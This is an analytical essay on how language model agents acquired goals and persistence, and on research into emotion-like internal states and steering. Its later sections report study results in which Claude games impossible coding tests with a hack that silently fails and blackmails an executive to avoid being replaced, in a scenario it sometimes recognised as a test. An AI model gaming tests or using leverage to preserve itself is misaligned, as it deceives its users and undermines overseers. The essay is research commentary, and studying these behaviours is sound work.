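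Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed this in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. They trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that people had written, then asked people to rank several of the model's responses to the same request. They trained a second model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to adjust the first model so that the second would score its responses highly. People preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was more useful because it responded to a request by trying to fulfil it. This training gave language models the first of the three abilities, having a goal, although the goal came from the user and lasted for one reply.

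The reward is the closest thing to an emotion that anyone designed into this step, since it marks a response as good or bad and the model learns from it. But the model receives no reward once training ends, just as Yoshida and Man's trained agent shared food without receiving any information about its partner's hunger. If the reward counted as an emotion, simple game-playing programs that learn from winning and losing would also count as emotional.

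### The loop and its alarms

A model trained this way runs only when software sends it text, and stops when its reply ends. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues described ReAct, a method that runs a model in a loop and has it write out its reasoning between actions. With one or two examples in its prompt and no further training, a model using ReAct beat systems trained specifically for tasks in a simulated household and on a shopping website.

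This comparison is the closest this history comes to a controlled experiment, because the model was the same with and without the loop. Any emotion-like states it had were available in both cases, but it could act on the world only in the loop. Those states therefore can't explain why it started acting, though they might have helped it act well.

The loop also helps an agent keep a goal, because the task stays in the text that the model reads at every step. Long tasks eventually produce too much text, so the harness has to shorten the record without losing the goal. OpenAI's release notes from September 2026 describe a managed harness that does this and also recovers from failures.

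Simon's interrupt system needs a process that is always watching for urgent conditions. A text-based model normally can't be that process, because it receives no news while it is writing unless the harness stops it. The watching therefore happens mostly in the harness, and many of its parts have close counterparts in his theory:

| Part of the harness | What sets it off | Counterpart in Simon's theory |
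|---|---|---|
| Timer | A scheduled time arrives | Fixed cycle with a slot for each goal |
| Event trigger | A message arrives or a file changes | Interruption by the environment |
| Token or time budget | Spending reaches a limit | Impatience |
| Retry limit | A set number of attempts fail | Discouragement |
| Finish check | The required tests pass | Achievement |
| Approval rule | The next action needs permission | None |

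These parts don't need valence, and they don't change how the model searches or remembers. Some aren't interrupts in Simon's sense. A timer that wakes an idle agent, for example, has no activity to suspend. A message that arrives halfway through a task does fit his sense better. Simon's theory puts noticing and choosing in one mind, but here they are split between two pieces of software. The harness inserts the message between two steps, and the model then works out whether to switch tasks.

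### How training taught persistence

Early agents were bad at sticking to a goal. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, often repeated the same failed step. Running the loop more times didn't help much if the model made poor use of each pass.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format. During training, the model's reasoning became much longer, and it began to check its work and try a different approach when one failed, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded persistence. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. Developers have since used the same kind of training for longer tasks with tools, where the reward can depend on whether a program passes its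 tests.

Training can make an agent persistent even if nobody asks for persistence. Suppose each attempt to fix a bug has a 30% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, and the reward is 1 for a fix minus 0.02 for each attempt. An agent that always stops after one attempt gets an average reward of 0.28. An agent that tries up to five times, stopping once it succeeds, fixes the bug 83% of the time, uses 2.8 attempts on average and gets an average reward of about 0.78. Training will favour the second policy. Without a penalty for each attempt, the reward never favours giving up, so the harness has to set the limit.

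An agent that could distinguish a hopeless bug from one it had nearly fixed would earn even more reward. So this kind of training may also favour something like Carver and Scheier's progress signal, even if the developers never thought of building one. That possibility is the best argument against the view that software alone explains how language models became agents.

Reinforcement learning has improved models less at choosing between goals when nobody can check the choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way models are trained explains these results about as well as a lack of feeling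 for what matters would. A program can check a proof automatically, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

### How long a task can current agents finish?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Its original paper, from March 2025, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that take people far longer and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update.

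A 50-minute horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people 50 minutes, and the agent may finish them much sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and the tasks are self-contained. So the time listed for a task is closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need.

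The horizon is evidence that agents can stay on one goal through many steps, but it also depends on skill. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. A 50-minute horizon then means a 56% chance per hour, and a 24-hour horizon would mean about 2.8%. An agent could lower its risk from 56% to 2.8% by making fewer mistakes, by noticing and repairing them, or by giving up less often, and only the last two have much to do with persistence.

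The exact lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

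The length of task an agent can complete, called its time horizon, appears to be much shorter in company work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real work relies on unwritten context and unclear aims, so the gap may reflect difficulty understanding what people want more than difficulty working for long periods. Even on these shorter tasks, agents act, check the result and continue.

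### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Researchers have tried in two studies to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its skill at reaching it. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their capabilities and found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance. Motivational prompts made only a moderate difference.

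Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, 300 random grids and had it walk to a goal square ten times in each. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open floors to mazes. The model could see the whole grid, and the software ended a run once the model had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route, to catch it walking back and forth. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, and on the largest, 78.7% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the goal rather than to a familiar layout.

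A wrong move can mean that the agent has stopped pursuing the goal or that its map of the grid is wrong. To tell which, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstructions put the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but reproduced the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map, although chance could account for some of these matches, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid.

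The probes also found signs of a plan. They correctly predicted the model's next action 41.5% of the time before it had reasoned about its move and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. They could also roughly estimate the number of steps in the whole route, which is one ingredient of a progress signal. The researchers didn't look for the other ingredients or for anything like affect, so their results show that a model can represent a goal and a route but leave open whether it also represents how well things are going.

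When the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent's attraction to the key came from training on human text, though nobody designed it and the task didn't require it. Emotion-like states could have arisen in the same way.

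### Agents that act without being asked

Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes a 2025 agent that could work for up to an hour on a job someone gave it. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that also look for work themselves. They can browse, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Since December they have been available to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

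No person asked for that check, but something still had to start the model. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, describes how dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, run scheduled checks and review connected apps between conversations. According to Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, the tools for this background research are read-only, and users can also message a dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. Reynar quotes OpenAI as saying that dots start investigating immediately when a bug appears in the company's Slack. Two other OpenAI products use the same kinds of trigger. Tasks in ChatGPT Work start on a schedule or when a monitored event occurs, according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*. Workspace Agents run on a schedule or respond to requests in Slack, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace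 Agents in ChatGPT*.

The television refund probably combines these parts. A schedule or a new email starts the dot, which reads the receipt and the current price. The model judges that $300 matters to this user and finds the policy. An approval rule then holds the request until the user agrees. Only the judgement and the search need a language model. The amount of computing is also set partly outside the model, since Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes tasks to different models, some of them much cheaper to run.

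These facts are a problem for the common claim that AI is passive. *Emotive Drive* (2025), an anonymous essay, argues that AI lacks the intrinsic motivation that emotions give people, and that this confines it to being a "highly effective, albeit passive" problem solver. Moderators at the forum LessWrong rejected the essay as low quality, but its idea is still worth testing. The claim is out of date if "passive" means waiting to be asked, and METR's results count against it if "passive" means failing to continue without supervision.

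The claim is stronger if it is about final goals. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users to give the dot a goal, and says they can choose what it may do alone and pause it at any time. A dot that looks for savings on its own initiative is still serving its user's interests. But developers want agents to serve their users, so the absence of independent goals isn't evidence that agents need emotion to have them. The remedy *Emotive Drive* proposes doesn't need emotion either. It includes stored values, drives that fade over time and a reward for encountering the unexpected. Programmers were already using rewards of that last kind in the 2010s to make game-playing programs explore.

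Prompting helps patients with auto-activation deficit only partly and temporarily, whereas a timer can prompt a language model every half hour indefinitely. An unprompted model's inactivity also has a simpler explanation, which is that nothing has run it.

### Designed in, or picked up in training?

None of the four steps required anyone to design an emotion. Pretraining gave the model knowledge of how people pursue goals, instruction training made it take on a user's goal, the harness let it act and controlled when it started and stopped, and reinforcement learning improved its choice of actions and its persistence. On one reading, these steps fully explain how language models became agents, without any need for emotion.

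On the other reading, training recruited emotion-like states that nobody designed. Sofroniew and colleagues found that pretraining gives a model representations of emotion concepts, and reinforcement learning could make use of them if they help to earn reward. Researchers have reported that reinforcement learning recruits a representation of how well the model is doing. The history is compatible with this reading because it records what developers intended, which may differ from what training produced. It does rule out the idea that engineers had to understand emotion and build it in before a model could act.

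The two readings predict different results when researchers suppress the suspected state. An agent might complete 60% of long tasks but 90% of the same steps when it gets them one at a time. If suppressing the state cuts long-task completion to 30% and leaves the single steps at 90%, the state probably helps the agent choose or persist. If both figures fall, the intervention may simply have damaged the model, which researchers can check by suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same strength. If neither changes, the first reading gains support, but the result isn't conclusive because an intervention can miss a state that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could read the grid from single layers of their model, but changing one layer at a time had no effect on its moves.

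It would also help to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the model becomes more persistent while the state and its influence stay the same, training improved persistence in some other way. Even if the state clearly matters in today's agents, they might rely on it only because training on human text had already produced it. To find out whether agents need it, researchers would have to train one on text without emotional content, give it the same rewards, and see whether it still learned to persist and whether a similar state formed anyway.

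## Emotion-like states inside language models

Training may have given language models emotion-like states that nobody designed, and researchers can look for those states directly. For each token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A concept such as "desperate" often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Once researchers have found that direction, they can measure how strongly it is active at any point in a text, which can show that the state accompanies a behaviour. To test whether the state influences the behaviour, they can add more of that direction while the model runs and see what changes, a method called steering.

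### Finding an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, such as "blissful", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied a lot in neutral text. The remaining direction was the emotion vector.

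Suppose a model had only two activations. If they averaged (5, 1) in stories about desperate people and (2, 1) across all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would be the difference, (3, 0). Steering towards "desperate" adds a small vector in that direction, and researchers state its length as a fraction of the activations' usual length. If the activations were (6, 8) and their usual length was 10, steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 would change them to (6.5, 8), and steering away from it would change them to (5.5, 8).

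The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol and asks for more. Just before Claude replied, the "terrified" vector was clearly more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the messages differed by only one digit. The vectors differ from one another mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as do people's ratings of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might give the same result. Any system trained on enough text about emotions would probably represent how they relate to one another, so this structure alone is no evidence that the model uses the representations for anything.

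### Emotion vectors and preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, the researchers listed 64 activities and had it choose between every pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

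The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to have the largest effects.

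This is evidence that the vectors can influence how Claude ranks activities, which is one of the functions theories assign to emotion. But Claude never did any of the activities, and steering the description of an option may only make it sound better. The model already had similar preferences before its training as an assistant, though it was less averse to unsafe and harmful tasks. Much of the ranking therefore seems to come from human text, as the inheritance reading predicts.

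### Budgets, impossible tests and blackmail

Real work offers a better test than hypothetical choices, but one example from an internal coding session is weak evidence about priorities. Claude noted in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens, so it needed to be efficient and continue with the remaining tasks. At that point, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less so. The situation resembled the coding agent's problem with its payment test. However, the researchers chose the example from transcripts with high activations and didn't steer the model, so the state may have had no effect. The token count was also in the text, and a calm planner would hurry too if it read that its budget was running out. Nor did Claude obviously change its priorities, since it went on with the tasks it already had.

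The researchers steered the model on programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. The largest test had 100,000 numbers and allowed a ten-thousandth of a second, but Python's built-in function took about five times as long. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, and a formula can add up such numbers almost instantly. Claude could cheat by checking whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, applying the formula. Such a function passes the tests but gives wrong answers without warning if the spacing changes after the tenth number.

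In one transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed, and less active once a cheating solution had passed the tests. Without steering, Claude cheated on this problem 30% of the time. It always cheated when the researchers steered it towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and never when they steered it away by the same amount. Across seven such problems, the cheating rate rose from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. That rise includes the effect of suppressing desperation, so it overstates the effect of adding desperation to the unsteered model. Steering with "calm" over the same range had the opposite effect, reducing cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

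Claude's aims of passing the tests and writing a function that works conflicted here. "Desperate" may have given more weight to passing the tests, or it may have made Claude less willing to give up, since the honest response was to stop and report that the test was too strict. The cheating rate can't show whether the ranking of Claude's aims changed or its persistence did.

In another test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, while steering away from "desperate", or towards "calm", reduced it to 0%. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often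 to blackmail anyone.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering toward "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so a negative state doesn't always make it more common. Steering slightly toward "angry" made blackmail more common, but steering strongly led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage. These differences make it unlikely that steering simply damages the model's judgement, but they don't settle whether the "desperate" vector works like desperation. Desperate people in stories often take drastic measures, so the vector may contain the idea of drastic measures and produce them directly, without a wider change in how the model works.

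### States that belong to the passage

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the text Claude is reading or about to write. A person who gets bad news, by contrast, usually stays upset for a while, even when thinking about something else. The vectors tend to reflect the user's emotions during the user's message and Claude's emotions during its reply. The model uses the same vectors for fictional characters, and the researchers found no separate set for the assistant.

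Emotion vectors depend somewhat on earlier context as well as the current words. In one pair of messages, the user says their marriage has been going well in one and badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector stayed higher throughout the description when the marriage was going well, and the gap was much larger just before Claude replied.

The researchers also looked for a signal that would show a speaker's emotion at every moment, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier to pick the right emotion out of 15. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across different kinds of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that most activated the classifier had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers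 concluded that if Claude has a lasting emotional state, either their method can't detect the form it takes or it exists only in stored information about earlier text, which the model retrieves when needed.

### How well things are going

Emotion vectors come from stories about people, so their effects might reflect human ideas about emotion more than anything an agent needs. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* by training language models in a maze made of emoji with no emotional associations. In one version, which the Hugging Face user davidafrica later replicated in *functional-wellbeing*, reaching one kind of tile earned 20 points, reaching another lost 10, and each step lost 0.1. The researchers computed one vector from the activations on rewarded routes and another from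 those on punished routes, then used both to steer models on tasks unrelated to mazes.

The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it pointed in a similar direction to negative emotion concepts. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, become less certain, refuse more requests, and go back over their own work more than was helpful. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The vectors also influenced models that had never seen the maze, which suggests that the training had used an existing representation. Han and colleagues call what it represents functional welfare, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* uses the term more broadly for the behaviour that expresses such an estimate, as when Google's Gemma 3 acts increasingly distressed after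 users keep rejecting its answers.

Cosine similarity shows how closely the two vectors oppose each other: it is −1 for exactly opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the replication, it was −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and −0.86 for the larger Qwen3-14B, compared with about −0.85 in the original experiment. Early in training, Qwen3-14B's similarity was +0.15. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that hadn't mastered the maze, ended at +0.09. So the opposition seems to develop as a model learns the task, although one failed run with Llama isn't enough to be sure.

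These results support the idea that training can recruit an emotion-like state that nobody designed, but they don't show that a model needs one. Most of the effects remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, so the process doesn't require rewards. Researchers could test whether the representation is essential by blocking it throughout training. If a model still learned the maze just as fast, that would show that the original model used the representation without needing it.

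In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to a progress signal. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the model has discovered the rule, it can detect the point in each new paragraph where it has satisfied it. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after that point and called the difference the value axis. The axis reliably distinguished before from after for 25 rules they hadn't used to construct it.

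Outside the game, on 455 problems from a difficult mathematics exam, the model's value on the axis was higher when it thought its answer was correct, and fell sharply just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model down the axis made it backtrack more often, and steering it up made it stick with its approach. On programming problems, steering it up made its solutions shorter, with fewer comments.

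This signal could help an agent decide when to persist. It estimates the chance of success, whereas the signal Carver and Scheier described compares the speed of progress with an expected speed. The two can differ, as they might for the earlier agent that had repaired 18 of its 20 tests and then got stuck. Jiang and colleagues' tests don't distinguish between them, since a sudden realisation that an approach is wrong would lower both.

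Jiang and colleagues also trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and then told them to use it in function and variable names. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, just as they did when the researchers steered the value axis up. Models that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. The learned attitude to a word evidently affected the models' confidence in their code, much as a good mood can affect a person's confidence in something unrelated. This is a defect, because the choice of variable names is no evidence that the code is correct.

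### Hidden valence

None of these experiments shows whether a state can keep influencing a model after the state has ended and left no trace in the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. For each token it processes, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in a KV cache. As it writes, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. The text normally determines what the cache contains, but Berg and Kaiser created different caches for the same text.

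In Berg and Kaiser's clearest experiment, a model wrote short passages, without steering, about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. They then had it reread the whole conversation, and steered it towards positive or negative states only during the turns about one zone. They turned the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so any difference in the choice had to come from the cache.

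Models preferred a zone more if its cached passages carried positive valence, and less if they carried negative valence. Stronger steering had a larger effect. This was clear in five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering hadn't simply made the zone's name more likely to appear. Most models could still repeat their earlier passages accurately, which suggests their memory of the passages' content was intact. In a related experiment, negative steering could reverse a preference for the zone that the text described more pleasantly.

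The cached state, though, seems to be attached to the zone rather than to the model. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya had made the visits. In the three models they tried, steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. A person with a bad memory of a restaurant wouldn't normally expect a stranger to share it. The state resembles Damasio's somatic markers, which attach a good or bad feeling to an option, more than a mood of the chooser.

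Comparing versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training showed where the effect came from. It was very small after pretraining and grew mostly during direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The valence vector hardly changed between stages, so the model could already represent good and bad after pretraining, and later training connected that representation to its choices. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, didn't strengthen the connection further.

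Berg and Kaiser also let this model remove the steering. It had one tool that would cancel an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response and another that would apply one. It cancelled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, weaker negative steering on about 21%, positive steering on 4–5%, and steering in random directions on about 7%. But it hardly ever sought out positive steering. Carver and Scheier's theory predicts this asymmetry, since an agent built as they describe corrects what is going badly without trying to feel as good as possible. A simpler explanation is that negative steering also makes the model's writing gloomier, and the model may cancel the steering because it infers from its own gloomy reports that something is wrong.

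### Are these emotions or concepts of emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts, not functional emotions. In their view, emotions interpret a situation in terms of what matters to the individual and reorganise how the individual processes information and acts. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows towards the threat, they make decisions faster, and their motivation shifts towards escape. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes, which last as long as the episode, as part of the fear itself.

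They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but point out that brain imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, while each of Claude's vectors is consistent. They think this makes a vector look more like the meaning of a word than a state that the system assembles afresh in each situation. This is a weak objection, because averaging the activations from 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ. A consistent state could also still do what emotions do, even if brains do it less consistently.

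Their objection about reorganisation is much stronger. They point out that Sofroniew and colleagues measured what Claude produces, such as its preferences and its rate of blackmail, but not the process that produces it. Every token passes through the same fixed sequence of computations, so they argue that nothing narrows the model's attention, speeds up its decisions or changes its motivation for any length of time. An emotion vector affects what comes next only as any other feature of the context does.

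Following the same fixed sequence for every token doesn't rule out reorganisation. Which earlier tokens the model draws on depends on its activations, so a state could in principle concentrate that attention on a threat. A model can't finish one token faster than another, but it can write more or fewer tokens of reasoning before it acts. Jiang and colleagues found that steering the value axis changes how often a model backtracks. Because backtracking takes time, this is some evidence that one internal state affects the pace of a decision. Whether any such state narrows attention is still unknown, and the experiments so far give no reason to assume that it does.

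There is also some evidence of broad effects on agents. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes steering both Qwen3-8B and a simple agent, with separate stages for planning, deciding and acting, along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Increasing a dimension didn't steadily raise or lower performance, and some settings improved it. In the agent, small biases accumulated from one decision to the next. For example, if steering raised the chance of accepting a flawed plan from 10% to 15% at each step, the chance of accepting at least one over ten steps would rise from about 65% to 80%.

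Sun and colleagues' result answers part of Goldenberg and Gross's objection, since the same state affected several stages of the work. But Sun and colleagues maintained that state by steering the agent while it ran. An agent with an emotion would have to maintain the state without help.

### Can the loop make a state last?

A defender of functional emotions can reply that an agent doesn't need a state that stays active all the time, because the loop keeps earlier events in the text and the model can retrieve them through attention. Suppose the payment test fails at step 3 and the agent is writing documentation at step 20. Its "desperate" vector may be inactive for most of that step, but it could become active again each time the model attends to the failure. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest something similar, and warn that it may be wrong to expect persistence from a system that can retrieve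 any earlier moment as needed.

Berg and Kaiser's results make the reply more plausible, because a cached state influenced the model's choice with the steering off. But they asked for the choice immediately after the last visit, so the experiment doesn't show how long the influence lasts. They also measured only one choice between two zones, which is much less than a lasting change in how an agent notices, remembers and takes risks.

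Retrieval also differs from persistence when the earlier text is removed. When a task gets too long, the harness may replace the early text with a summary. The summary can mention that the payment test failed, but the model builds a new cache from it and loses anything that only the old cache contained. People can stay upset after they have forgotten what upset them, but an agent that depended entirely on retrieval couldn't, unless the summary was written in an anxious tone.

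Berg and Kaiser's method could settle much of this if researchers used it on working agents. They would run two copies of the coding agent on the same text and steer one of them towards "desperate" only while it processes the failed test. They would then feed both copies identical text at every later step and compare what each would do next:

- Duration: the number of steps for which the copies differ. A difference that fades over 20 steps would be more like an emotion than one that disappears at the next step.
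- Attention: the share of attention that goes to payment code during unrelated work. If this rose from 10% to 30%, the agent's attention would have narrowed in the way that Goldenberg and Gross require.
- Speed: the amount of reasoning the agent writes before it acts.
- Breadth: whether the size of its edits, the number of tests it runs and the files it retrieves all change together.
- Resistance: whether the difference remains after the text establishes that the test was out of date.

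A third copy of the model, steered equally hard in a random direction, would show which changes any disturbance can cause. Berg and Kaiser used random directions this way and also tried directions for ordinary contrasts, such as large versus small. In the five models with a clear effect, these contrasts influenced the choice less than valence did.

If all five measures changed, and the random direction did not affect them, Goldenberg and Gross would have good reason to accept the state as an emotion. They say that the substrate doesn't have to be biological, and give the example of a group of people whose shared fear redirects the group's attention. If only the choice at the next step changed, they would be right that the model has a concept of desperation that influences its output.

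### Do these states set priorities?

A state sets priorities in Simon's sense if it can make an agent drop what it is doing and turn to something else. None of these experiments showed a state doing that. Claude blackmailed and cheated to pursue aims that the scenario had already given it. The zones and the 64 activities were options that a prompt had put side by side. In each case, the state influenced a choice that the scenario or prompt had set up.

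The size of steering's effect also matters. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points, but being trusted with something important scored 1,882 points higher than helping to defraud elderly people. A 212-point increase can reorder activities that Claude likes about equally, but it wouldn't bring the fraud near the top. Berg and Kaiser's zones were meaningless, so there was little else to base a choice on. Claude already blackmailed in 22% of runs and cheated in 30% without added desperation, so steering increased behavior that was already fairly likely.

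The coding agent's imaginary scheduler scored the refunds at 2.7 and the failing test at 0.75. An emotion-like state that changes only close decisions would not change their order. To send the agent back to the test, the state would have to raise the test's score by a factor of at least 3.6. A state that could do this without new information about the bug would be setting the agent's priorities.

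The evidence is better for persistence. The value-axis signal falls just before a model changes its approach, and altering the signal changes how often the model does so. Carver and Scheier gave affect a similar role, although these experiments involved switching methods, not abandoning the goal. The signal also lacks much of what would make it an emotion. It could be only a running estimate of success, which an engineer could compute in the harness given good enough information about the model's work.

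## How language model agents divide effort between subgoals

Steering can change a model's choices, but it doesn't show how an agent spends its effort when nobody interferes. Records of agents working without steering are better evidence of this. The theories of emotion, their alternatives, and the simpler explanation that agents copy how people describe working all predict different patterns in those records.

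### Four predictions

- Interrupts: on Simon's theory, an agent without interrupts should do well on a queue of known jobs and badly when something urgent comes up halfway through.
- Progress signal: on Carver and Scheier's theory, an agent should work harder on a subgoal when progress falls behind the expected rate, then drop it once success looks unlikely.
- Metareasoning: effort should follow what more work is expected to gain, minus its cost. The agent should spend little on a subgoal that is nearly certain to succeed anyway, and little on a hopeless one once it has evidence that it is hopeless.
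- Imitation: an agent that learned from human text should reread, double-check and polish because engineers write about doing those things, whatever the payoff.

Varying the value of a goal can help show whether an agent uses a progress signal or metareasoning, since either kind of agent eventually gives up. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be fixable or hopeless, each attempt loses 1 point, and an attempt on a fixable bug works 40% of the time. If a fix is worth 10 points, the first attempt earns 2 points on average, before subtracting the point lost. Each failure makes it more likely that the bug is hopeless, so the expected earnings fall to 1.5, 1.1 and then 0.7. A metareasoning agent therefore stops after three failures, when another attempt would lose more than it earns on average. If a fix is worth 20 points, the agent makes a fourth attempt. An agent that only compared its speed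 with an expected speed would treat the two bugs alike. An imitating agent might try harder on whichever bug report sounded more serious.

The predictions apply only to choices the model makes. If the harness picks the next job or ends the run, the result is evidence about the harness.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research is a good test of allocation because experiments use up limited computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models open-ended AI research problems and 40 hours on one graphics processor for each problem. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score in 20 hours instead of 40 counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5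 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This fits metareasoning, since an efficient researcher runs the experiments most likely to change what to do next, and knowing which results are predictable helps in choosing them. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. But remembering what had worked for other people could also explain much of the models' success. The researchers classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature.

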